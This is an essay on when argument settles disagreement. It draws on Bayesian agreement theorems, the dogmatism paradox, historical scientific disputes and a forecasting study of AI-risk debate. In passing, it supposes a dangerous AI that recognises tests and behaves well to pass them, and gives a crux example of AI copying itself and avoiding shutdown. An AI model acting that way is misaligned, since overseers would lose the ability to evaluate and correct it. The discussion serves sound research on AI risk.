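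An argument can look like a stalemate before it is resolved. Suppose somebody draws a number from 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob want the probability that it is 3 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or equal to 9. The number is 1.

Alice knows the number is in 1–3 and says 1/3. She would have said the same for 4–6, so Bob learns only that it isn't 7, 8 or 9. He already knew that, and he says 1/2. Alice can now tell that Bob's group is 1–4, but this doesn't narrow her own range, so she repeats 1/3. If the number had been 4, she would now be certain of it. Because her answer hasn't changed, Bob can rule out 4, and he lowers his own answer to 1/3.

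Bob learned something from Alice's refusal to change her number. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two people can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree, though such cases are rare. So a few rounds without movement in a debate between ideal reasoners wouldn't prove that the next round is useless. Between real people, a repeated position usually carries much less information, because people tend to repeat themselves whatever they have heard.

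The number of rounds in that proof depends on how many possible states of the world there are, as *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) points out, and for a question like AI risk that would be an enormous number. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, wondered whether honest people might fail to agree just because the conversation would take too long. He found that it needn't. To get within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, two people with a common prior need to exchange on the order of

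1 / (δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. To be 90% sure of getting within 10 percentage points, that is about 1 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor, and each can be as short as two bits. That is a lot of messages for a conversation but very few for two people who may each have read thousands of papers.

He also shows how strange such a conversation would be. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If they are ideal reasoners with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, though most people would guess 10% or 15%. He may know things that take him above or below 90%, but if she could predict which, she would already have changed her own estimate. An alignment researcher who can reliably predict that a sceptic will answer "still too high" is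 not in a debate between ideal reasoners with a common prior.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each hold a random bit, like the result of a private coin toss, and estimate the probability that the bits differ. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, although they could settle the question by telling each other their bits. Two people who compare only their probabilities of catastrophe can likewise miss what they would learn from comparing their reasons.

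### Why more evidence may not bring people together

Even if ideal debaters always converge, real ones may fail to without anyone being dishonest or irrational. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a paper that Econlib quotes, write that according to well-known theory honest disagreement of this kind "is impossible", but they add that Aumann's result needs many strong assumptions.

Aumann himself noted that people who respect each other still disagree heartily about probabilities, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. Aaronson found that the length of the conversation wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, and blamed the assumption of a common prior instead. He argues that children who go to Sunday school are not updating a prior over religions that they share with everyone else. Cowen and Hanson ask where different priors come from, since it is hard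 to see why you should trust an opinion if different genes would have given you the opposite one.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people with different priors can keep disagreeing however much evidence they share, if they are even slightly unsure how to interpret it. In the usual model, everyone knows how often a given signal appears if a hypothesis is true and how often if it is false, so they end up agreeing once they have seen enough signals to work out the frequency. But if they are unsure of those rates, the same frequency could fit whether the hypothesis is true or false.

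Two hypothetical researchers both give a 50% chance that an AI system is safe. They test it thousands of times, and it behaves well in 99% of the tests. The first thinks this result is nine times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one, so she moves to 90%. The second thinks a dangerous system would recognise the tests and behave just as well, so he stays at 50%. Another million tests would measure more exactly how often the system behaves well, but if the figure stays at 99%, neither has a reason to change their estimate. They can still disagree about whether the system is safe even if they make the same prediction about the next test.

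Acemoglu and colleagues defend their assumption with the example of a university president deciding on a promotion. The head of department has told her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work, and the candidate has three papers in it. Two more would impress her further, but 2,000 more would make her start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. Even people who seem sure what a piece of evidence means can come to question it.

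Even when the doubt is vanishingly small, the disagreement can be large. In such cases each person is nearly certain that they will end up with the right answer and the other won't. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the probability of surprising frequencies falls off. In the main example, people end up agreeing if it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution, but may not if it falls off more slowly. Two people may also nearly agree for a long time, then drift apart once they start relying on finer details of the data.

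So if two people fail to converge, at least one of the conditions for agreement doesn't hold. They might have started from different priors, distrust each other's reports, or read the same evidence differently, or one of them might be reasoning badly. The failure alone doesn't show which of these is the cause, or who is right. A researcher therefore can't infer that a critic is arguing in bad faith just because the critic has seen all her evidence and hasn't changed his mind.

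Before a result comes in, she can try to find out by asking what each of them would conclude from either outcome. If they would read the result the same way, it is a possible crux, and they can stop arguing and wait for it. (Forecasters have tried to measure how much particular AI risk cruxes are worth.) If they would read it differently, more results of that kind won't bring them closer to agreement, and they would do better to use the next round to discuss why.

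### May a researcher ignore an argument unheard?

Everything so far assumes that an argument might be worth hearing. In 1972, the philosopher Saul Kripke described a line of reasoning that implies some arguments are never worth hearing. If you know something is true, you know that any evidence against it is misleading, because that evidence points to something false. You should disregard evidence you know is misleading. So once you know something, you can disregard all future evidence against it. This conclusion seems dogmatic, even though each step looks reasonable.

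The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a man who knows his car is in the car park. A reliable colleague, Doug, says he saw a car just like it being towed away. By Kripke's reasoning, the man can dismiss the report as misleading. He can also dismiss a phone call from the towing company, and even the empty parking space.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who first published the paradox, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once Doug spoke, the man no longer knew where his car was, so he no longer knew that Doug's report was misleading. Most epistemologists accepted this answer, but Kripke pointed out that a quick-thinking dogmatist, while he still knows where his car is, can protect that knowledge by arranging never to hear from Doug.

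Bob Beddor uses Good's theorem against this manoeuvre. He argues that if it is irrational to turn down free evidence, it is also irrational to plan to turn it down. His argument applies only to free evidence. A person can have good reason to avoid evidence that isn't free, even if she doesn't know that it is misleading.

Harman's answer also doesn't rule out a milder dogmatism, in which people dismiss evidence too weak to destroy what they know. Rachel Fraser's example is the physicist Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron using tiny charged droplets and left out many droplets whose results were far from the value he expected. He won a Nobel Prize, and his defenders might say that he was right to use good data to identify bad data, but Fraser thinks the procedure is circular.

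A researcher can make the same mistake with small objections. Suppose her credence in H is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and she hears three independent objections, each twice as likely to come up if H is false as if it is true. Each one halves her odds, so they fall to 2 to 1, then 1 to 1, then 1 to 2, a credence of about 0.33. Any one objection would leave her at 0.67 and still choosing project X. If she dismisses each one for that reason and goes back to 0.8 every time, she will never notice that together they should have made her switch.

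In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, a summary of his 2018 book, Fantl (2024) accepts the dogmatist's conclusion outright. He counts you as open-minded towards an argument only if you are willing to lose confidence in your view after spending time on the argument, finding every step compelling, and failing to find a flaw. He thinks you sometimes shouldn't be open-minded in this sense, because you can know that a claim is true even when you can't answer an argument against it. Nearly everyone is in this position with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. Fantl holds that you should act on what you know, and that if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it.

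He means this to cover controversial subjects such as vaccines, global warming and who shot John F. Kennedy. He even thinks amateurs can be better protected than experts. If you know little about statistics, it is no surprise that you see no flaw in a statistical argument, so your failure to find one tells you little.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* objects that if an amateur is easily fooled by arguments against her view, she is just as easily fooled by arguments for it. The reviewer thinks that when a layperson is right to ignore a clever argument, it's usually because she can rely on experts who haven't been persuaded by it. Otherwise, if a novice and an expert both failed to find a flaw in the same argument, the novice could still know the truth while the expert no longer did.

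The reviewer also accuses Fantl of "ostrich epistemology". Fantl agrees that you would stop knowing that Washington was the first US president if many historians testified on television that he wasn't, but his view apparently implies that you should change the channel before hearing them.

Fantl answers the worry that people will abuse his principle by saying that people can misapply any true principle. You can give a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, and this remains true even though some people will be wrong about what is in the dish. This is a fair defence, but the principle still gives little help in practice. You can check a dish for peanuts by reading the label, but people on both sides of the AI risk debate feel that they know they are right, and Fantl says he has little advice on how to tell when you actually know.

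Fantl doubts there is much point in engaging with an argument you have already decided not to be moved by. If you admit your mind is made up, the other person has little reason to listen, and if you hide it, you are deceiving them. McCormick, in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that such conversations can do good without any troubling deception, and that we have reason to try when harmful false beliefs are spreading. Fantl concedes that some people can do this, but he thinks it takes unusual charm, and he has never managed it himself.

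An alignment researcher can use Fantl's principle for some narrow claims, such as that AI can do something it has already done. It doesn't cover her forecasts, because someone with a credence of 0.8 in H doesn't know that H is true, and hardly anyone is in a position to know whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

She can still leave a critique unread because it would take a week and probably wouldn't change anything she does, but then she shouldn't treat it as answered. In the example with the two projects, her credence rose from 0.8 to 0.856 only because she had listened to the critic and he had failed to produce the argument. If she doesn't listen to him, her credence should stay at 0.8.

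## How have past scientific disputes closed or stalled?

A researcher deciding whether to keep debating a critic needs some idea of how often argument settles a dispute. Past scientific disputes are a useful but imperfect guide. Some ended within a few years and some took half a century. Physicists have been arguing about the meaning of quantum mechanics since the 1920s.

### Ways a dispute can end

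Philosophers and historians call the end of a scientific dispute its closure. Between 1978 and 1982, more than thirty scholars in an American project studied how closure happens, and *Scientific Controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987) collects the results. The cases include disputes over laetrile, a supposed cancer drug, and over whether homosexuality was a disease.

In his chapter of that book, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, Beauchamp (1987) points out that a controversy can end without anyone finding the truth. He distinguishes five kinds of ending, which Vallverdú (2005) presents alongside other people's lists in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*

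A dispute closes by sound argument when one side produces evidence or reasoning that settles the question by the standards of the field. Closure by consensus is weaker: the people involved agree that the results are good enough to stop arguing, although nobody has a conclusive argument. In a procedural closure, people follow rules set in advance for ending the dispute. American psychiatrists did this in 1974, when 58% of those voting chose to uphold the removal of homosexuality from their manual of mental disorders. The parties can also negotiate an ending that suits them, or the dispute can die a natural death because everyone has moved on to other problems.

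In another chapter, the philosopher Ernan McMullin gives a simpler list of how disputes end: "resolution" through evidence and reasoning, "closure" through politics, law or ethics, and abandonment. Most writers use "closure" for all three.

It can be hard to tell which way a dispute ended. In the 1970s the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control cancer. Mayo Clinic specialists ran two randomised trials, in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. Most cancer researchers would call that closure by sound argument. In a 1995 survey of how social scientists study controversies, Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards describe another reading. On this account, the Mayo researchers designed the trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, and the medical profession ended the dispute by denying Pauling a platform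 for his criticisms and blocking further trials. Both accounts could be partly true, since a trial can be sound even if its critics never get a proper hearing.

People also close disputes by copying each other. In 1969 the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate as a suspected cause of cancer. Vallverdú recounts that Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow within 72 hours, and that many European countries banned it without running their own tests. Most of what looked like a growing consensus among countries came from one set of results.

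### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He noted that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and that matching rock layers and fossils of the same reptiles and land plants are found on both sides of the Atlantic. He also pointed to traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot, such as India.

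Many geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener answered that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge could no more sink than an iceberg could. This was a good argument, but his explanation of what moved the continents was much weaker. He suggested tidal forces and a force from the Earth's rotation, and the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too small. Wegener also relied on measurements that put Greenland's movement away from Europe at more than ten metres a year, when the true figure is about two centimetres.

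At a symposium in New York in 1926, many of the speakers attacked Wegener's theory of continental drift. Wegener died four years later, but the argument continued. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust might carry the continents along, which is close to the modern view. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a book with many more matches between the southern continents. Neither changed many minds in Europe or North America. Both sides argued about the same kind of evidence from the same continents, and each already had a way of explaining it.

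The evidence that ended the dispute came from the sea floor. Lava that erupts at a mid-ocean ridge records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and every so often the field reverses. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, reasoned that if new sea floor forms at the ridges and spreads outwards, as the American geologist Harry Hess had proposed, it should carry stripes of normal and reversed magnetism in the same order on both sides. (Lawrence Morley, a Canadian, had the same idea, and two journals turned his paper down.) The stripes also give a speed. If a reversal that happened 780,000 years ago left its mark 35 km from the ridge, the floor on that side has been moving at

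35 km / 780,000 years = about 4.5 cm a year.

In 1966, researchers at Columbia University published a nearly symmetrical magnetic profile across a ridge in the South Pacific. The stripes matched the sequence of magnetic reversals that other scientists had found in lava on land. Earthquake records then confirmed the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson's prediction about which way the rock on either side of certain faults should slide. By the early 1970s, most earth scientists accepted that continents move.

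The earlier debate had ruled out the forces Wegener proposed, prompted Holmes to think of better ones, and left a catalogue of rocks and fossils that the new theory could explain at once. But by about 1940, more debate between the same people would probably have achieved very little.

Geologists accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s while still unsure what moves the plates. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that the lack of a mechanism can't have been the whole reason they had rejected drift earlier. American geologists in particular thought Wegener had gone about science the wrong way, by starting with a theory and then looking for evidence to support it. So a critic's most prominent objection may not be the one that keeps him unconvinced, and a researcher could spend months answering it without bringing him any closer to agreeing.

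### Joseph Weber's gravitational waves

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber, of the University of Maryland, reported detecting gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. His detectors were aluminium bars weighing about a ton and a half, one in Maryland and the other near Chicago. He took it as a sign of passing waves if both were disturbed at the same moment more often than chance would allow. He was finding about 1,000 times as many waves as physicists expected from Einstein's theory, according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2017). His results were still credible enough for other groups to build their own detectors, but six experiments found nothing.

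The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists across North America about this and other disputes in 1972, and later went back to ask what had changed their minds. His book *Changing Order* (1985) uses the case to illustrate what he calls the experimenter's regress. You can tell whether a new kind of detector works by checking that it gives the right result, but if the right result is in dispute, you need a working detector to find out what it is. Weber could say that the other groups found nothing because their detectors were bad, and they could treat his repeated detections as evidence that his own was faulty.

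Collins thinks that negotiation among scientists, influenced partly by their careers and interests, eventually breaks the circle. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, thinks the evidence was enough to settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote, gives his side. The critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and could pick them up with their own method of analysis, but not with Weber's preferred one. Weber replied that real gravitational waves produced longer pulses, which his method handled better. So the critics also ran his method on their own data, and it still showed no waves. They swapped data and computer programs with each other to look for mistakes.

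Critics found several errors in Weber's work on gravity waves. In Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, an exchange of letters from December 1974, Richard Garwin of IBM described a programming error that had created nearly all of the "real" coincidences on one four-day tape. Weber had also reported a suggestive match between signals from his detector and one in Rochester, New York, but one laboratory had recorded the time in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, so the matched signals were four hours apart.

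Garwin's colleague James Levine then showed that choosing thresholds by their results could produce a large excess of coincidences from pure noise. He generated two streams of random numbers, cut them into 40 segments and tried three thresholds on each stream, which gave nine combinations per segment. For each segment, he kept the combination that produced the most coincidences. Chance alone should have given about 1,811 in total, with a standard deviation of 42. He got 258 more than that, or about six standard deviations. This didn't prove that Weber had picked his thresholds this way, but it meant that readers couldn't assess an impressive excess unless they knew exactly how he had chosen his data.

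Weber made some fair points in his reply. He wrote that other laboratories had made larger errors in processing the same tape, and that IBM's detector was one of the least sensitive in operation. With the programming error corrected, he still found eight events a day. By their next published exchange, in November 1975, the two men had almost stopped answering each other. In *More on gravity waves*, Garwin complained that Weber hadn't addressed his main charge, that the Maryland group had published no credible evidence. Weber responded that three independent scientists had checked the tape, and that it showed an excess of 5.7 standard deviations.

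By then, most physicists had decided against Weber. Collins doesn't think the calibration tests forced them to. Someone could have questioned whether an artificial pulse affects a bar the same way a gravitational wave does, and Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept the test. Collins denies ever saying that the critics were irrational. In *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin concedes that the gravitational-wave experiment is not at all typical of physics experiments.

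Collins is right that a determined person can get around any single check. But by 1975 Weber needed several unrelated things to be true at once. Gravitational waves had to be far more common than theory allowed, their pulses had to have an unusual shape, and his method had to be able to find them in his data but not in anyone else's. He had an answer to each objection, but together the answers were hard to believe. Physicists could reach that judgement without his agreement, and Collins (2011) writes in *Gravity's Ghost* that Weber never agreed.

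The debate was productive while people were still finding mistakes. It prompted them to share data, and Weber's critics credited him with starting the field. After 1975, further debate achieved much less. Weber published a long defence in 1976, including evidence that his signal didn't depend on the choice of threshold, and a further letter in 1977. By 1981 other scientists had cited the two papers seven times in all, never very favourably, and nobody had tried to answer the point about thresholds. They still took some of his later ideas seriously, and other physicists tested a new way of detecting neutrinos that he proposed in 1984.

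In September 2015 the LIGO observatory made the first direct detection of gravitational waves, which were far too faint for Weber's much less sensitive bars to detect. Weber had been right that gravitational waves exist, but many of his critics had believed that too. The dispute was over whether he had detected them.

### Neural networks after 1969

In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron to the press. It was a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns into classes by adjusting the strength of its connections, and Rosenblatt had high hopes for it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at MIT, were leading supporters of a rival approach, programming computers with explicit symbols and rules. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections can't perform certain simple tasks without becoming impractically large.

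The best-known example needs only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. A unit should fire if exactly one of them is 1. It adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights w₁ and w₂, and fires if the total is more than a threshold θ. To get all four cases right, it needs

0 ≤ θ, w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The middle two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so the last condition must fail and no choice of weights will work.

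An extra layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and the output fires when only the "at least one" unit is on. Minsky and Papert knew that such networks could compute more, but nobody had a good general method for training the extra layer. They reported "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called testing that judgment an important research problem.

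Many people in AI treated the dispute over neural networks as settled. In the official history, Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks were a dead end, and research stopped until the 1980s. Mikel Olazaran interviewed people from both sides for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He found that research had continued on a small scale, and that people in the field had read much more into the proofs than they contained. Symbolic AI was doing well at the time and competing for the same money, which helps explain why so few people asked what Minsky and Papert had proved. Rosenblatt, the obvious person to raise the question, died in 1971.

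In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with extra layers could learn useful things by passing output errors backwards to adjust the earlier connections. Paul Werbos had described a version of the method in 1974, but few people noticed. In a new edition of their book in 1988, Minsky and Papert were still sceptical that the approach would work on large problems. Answering them took much faster computers and much more data. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and nearly all the leading AI systems today are neural networks.

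*Perceptrons* settled the narrow dispute, about what a single-layer network can do, in 1969 with proofs that are still correct. The broader dispute, about whether networks with more layers were worth pursuing, closed because enough people with influence over jobs and grants shared Minsky's hunch that they weren't. The debate gave later researchers a clear statement of the problem they had to solve, but someone who had spent the 1970s trying to argue Minsky out of his hunch would have done better to work on training methods.

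### The interpretation of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics predicts the results of experiments extremely well, but physicists disagree about what is physically happening. The theory describes a particle by a wave function, from which physicists calculate the probability of each possible result, but when they measure the particle, they find just one. On the Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg in the 1920s, it makes no sense to ask what the particle was doing before the measurement. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result happens, each in its own branch of reality. In David Bohm's pilot-wave theory, a wave guides particles that have definite positions at all times.

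In 2025 *Nature* published a survey of more than 1,100 physicists on their favoured interpretation of quantum mechanics. Of the respondents, 36% chose Copenhagen, 17% chose approaches that treat the wave function as information rather than a physical thing, 15% chose many worlds and 7% chose Bohm's theory. Only 24% were confident that their choice was correct. Physicists who answered may care more about the question than those who didn't, but after about a hundred years of argument, able physicists who share the same equations and data still have no majority view.

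The dispute over how to interpret quantum mechanics has stalled mainly because interpretations such as many worlds and Bohm's predict the same result for every experiment that anyone can currently perform. A minority of physicists prefer theories in which wave functions occasionally collapse on their own. These theories make slightly different predictions, and experiments have already ruled out some versions of them.

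Part of the dispute has closed, though. In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues argued that quantum mechanics must be incomplete, and some physicists hoped that each particle carried hidden instructions that fixed its measurement results in advance. This looked like a matter of taste for nearly thirty years, until the physicist John Bell found a way to test the idea in 1964.

Suppose two people in distant laboratories each receive one particle from a pair. One of them can measure either property A or property A′ of hers, and the other can measure B or B′ of his. Every result is +1 or −1. If the particles carry instructions for all four measurements, and nothing done in one laboratory affects the other, then for each pair

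A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′)

must be either 2 or −2, because one of the brackets is always zero and the other is 2 or −2. The average over many pairs must therefore lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts that for some measurements it can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. (This version of the test dates from 1969.) Experimenters began running such tests in the 1970s, and by 2015 they had closed the most important loopholes. The average goes above 2.

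So almost everyone now agrees that particles don't carry local instructions of this kind. Bohm's theory survived because, in it, distant particles do affect each other. The debate about interpretation was worth having, since Bell came to his result through his interest in Bohm's work, and physicists have since used the same effects to design secure communications. But it produced results when someone turned part of it into a prediction on which the sides differed. Further argument over the rest has mostly clarified the positions.

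### Do opponents have to die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents change their minds. If he was right, there would be little point in alignment researchers and senior sceptics arguing with each other.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happens to a field when its star scientist dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and used an algorithm that finds related articles to define the small fields each had worked in. They then compared publications in those fields, before and after the death, with publications in similar fields whose stars had lived, to account for the many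 other reasons the number of articles in a field rises and falls.

After a star scientist died, the star's coauthors published about a fifth fewer articles in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Within about five years, these outsiders had made up for the missing articles. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of the outsiders came from other fields and were not the star's established rivals.

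Few of the stars could have kept outsiders away directly, for instance by editing a journal or sitting on a grant committee. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the star's own field. Outsiders also entered more slowly where the star's former collaborators were close-knit or controlled funding and journals.

These findings support a weaker claim than Planck's. The study measured who published, and an 8% rise in outsiders' articles doesn't show whether anyone had refused to accept a new truth. The stars may well have been right about most things. The data also cover only the life sciences and stars who died in mid-career, who may have had more influence over their fields than retired scientists do.

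In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues tested Planck's claim directly by checking whether older scientists were slower to accept evolution. Among several dozen British scientists who were alive when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how quickly they accepted it. Tuzo Wilson argued against continental drift well into his career, but in his fifties he became one of its most important supporters.

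A scientific dispute can close even if some participants never concede. Jeffreys never accepted continental drift and died in 1989, about twenty years after that dispute had closed. Weber still maintained that he had detected gravitational waves when he died in 2000, a quarter of a century after the dispute over his claim had closed. Other scientists didn't need either man's consent to settle these disputes. Alignment researchers don't have to convert the most famous sceptic either, if the people who are still making up their minds can see the evidence for themselves.

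### Why some closed and others stalled

The disputes that closed did so after someone obtained a result that only one side could easily explain. Magnetic stripes on the sea floor were far easier to explain if the floor was spreading, and researchers could see whether networks with extra layers learned. These results came from ship surveys, bigger detectors or faster computers rather than from further argument, and people outside the dispute could check them. Nobody has found such a result for the part of quantum mechanics that remains open, although the physicists who disagree are as able and honest as the geologists were.

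The disputes that stalled therefore don't seem to have lacked intelligence or goodwill. A dispute's length also doesn't prove that evidence can't help. In the non-classical ion debate, chemists argued for decades over the structure of certain short-lived carbon compounds. *Resolving a Controversy* rejects the idea that scientific method had broken down. It attributes the delay to the fact that many explanations in theoretical organic chemistry are rules of thumb, which are useful but rarely give predictions precise enough to rule out a rival.

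This pattern is partly circular. We call the magnetic stripes decisive partly because we know they ended the argument. A geologist in 1955 could not have known that the answer would come from the sea floor, and plenty of other promising evidence has led nowhere. A historian writing in 1980 might have cited neural networks as a dispute that mathematics had closed for good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* warns that the actual history of science is difficult to separate from what philosophers expect to find in it.

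The cases are also famous, and disputes usually become famous because they ended in a surprising way. Wegener is well known, while most people who proposed equally bold theories and were wrong have been forgotten. Even lists of vindicated outsiders are unreliable. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* checks the first ten entries on a widely shared online list. Two of the stories held up and two more were half true. Most of the other entries had met only brief doubt, had belonged to a respectable minority, or had never faced the ridicule the list described. The geologist J Harlen Bretz did endure decades of scorn for claiming that a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. But a critic of alignment research provides no evidence for his view by comparing himself to Bretz or Wegener, and neither does an alignment researcher by recalling when nobody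 took her field seriously.

These cases can suggest questions to ask about a dispute, such as what result would embarrass each side and who could obtain it. But a researcher can't use them to estimate the odds that her own dispute will close. She would need to know how all disputes of that kind turned out, including the dull ones, and nobody has such a list.

AI risk differs from all four cases because the decisive observation may be the harm itself. If continents had turned out not to move, Wegener's supporters would only have lost an argument, and physicists could wait forty years for a better detector without harming anyone. But only an existential catastrophe would settle the dispute over advanced AI in favour of the worried side, and by then it would be too late for anyone to use the answer. The sceptics can't be proved right quickly either, since each year without a catastrophe is only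 weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

People on both sides would therefore have to accept less direct evidence, as the geologists did. Nobody measured the continents moving until the 1980s, more than a decade after the argument ended. The magnetic stripes on the seafloor were enough because they had no good rival explanation. Evidence about AI usually does have one. If a system behaves badly in a test, a sceptic can say that the researchers set it up to fail, and if it behaves well, a worried researcher can say that it recognised the test.

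## What happened when both sides of the AI risk debate argued at length?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of various disasters that threaten humanity. They had four months to try to change each other's minds, with incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much.

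Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant who took AI seriously said he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed with him, so he wasn't ready to explain his views.

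In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people, more time and AI as the only topic. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test or an inquiry together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the work in December 2025.

### Eight weeks of argument

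The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the earlier tournament (nine superforecasters and two subject experts), all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

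Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

The participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators stepped in when an exchange turned combative. The sceptics also had a reading list and three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

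By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had gone from 25% to 20%.

Even that probably overstates the arguments' effect. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the political response as a reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the sceptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

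### Could each side state the other's case?

People may argue for weeks without agreeing because they misunderstand each other. To check this, Rosenberg and colleagues asked every participant at the end for the three best arguments on each side.

The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is extremely hard, that the arguments for danger are mostly theory, and that people would probably control the technology in time. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments when they described the sceptics' view. The sceptics could also explain why the other side thought alignment was difficult and why companies might be careless.

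A reader of the institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted a gap, though. The concerned group's own list opened with the point that *avoiding* extinction also needs many things to go right, and this was missing from the sceptics' version of it. The omission matters more than it seems to. If extinction takes five independent steps, each with an even chance, its probability is

0.5⁵ = 0.031, or about 3%.

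If survival takes five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the probability of extinction is about 97%. So two people can agree that the future involves many uncertain steps and still reach opposite extremes, because they disagree about whether survival or extinction requires those steps. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making this point, so perhaps the sceptics rarely heard it.

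Some participants also complained that the other group still misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that understanding someone may take more than being able to list their arguments, but they doubt that misunderstanding was the main reason the groups disagreed. That seems right, since people who can describe a case this accurately are unlikely to be convinced by hearing it explained better.

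### The search for a crux

Another explanation is that the two groups expected different things in the next few years, in which case they could stop arguing and wait to see what happened. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them events that would either happen or not happen by 2030. The organisers turned the best of these into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

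For each event, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers worked out the rest. Suppose Alice puts catastrophe at 20%, thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would go up to 28% if it did. If it doesn't, her estimate has to fall to 15.7%, because

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

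The organisers then scored each question in two ways. Their "value of information" is how much the answer is expected to change one person's belief, whether or not it would change their decisions. "Value of discrimination" is how much closer the answer is expected to bring two people's beliefs.

A perfect crux would be an event that two people interpret the same way but disagree about the likelihood of. In one of the study's invented examples, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't, so by then they would agree almost completely. They disagree now because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%.

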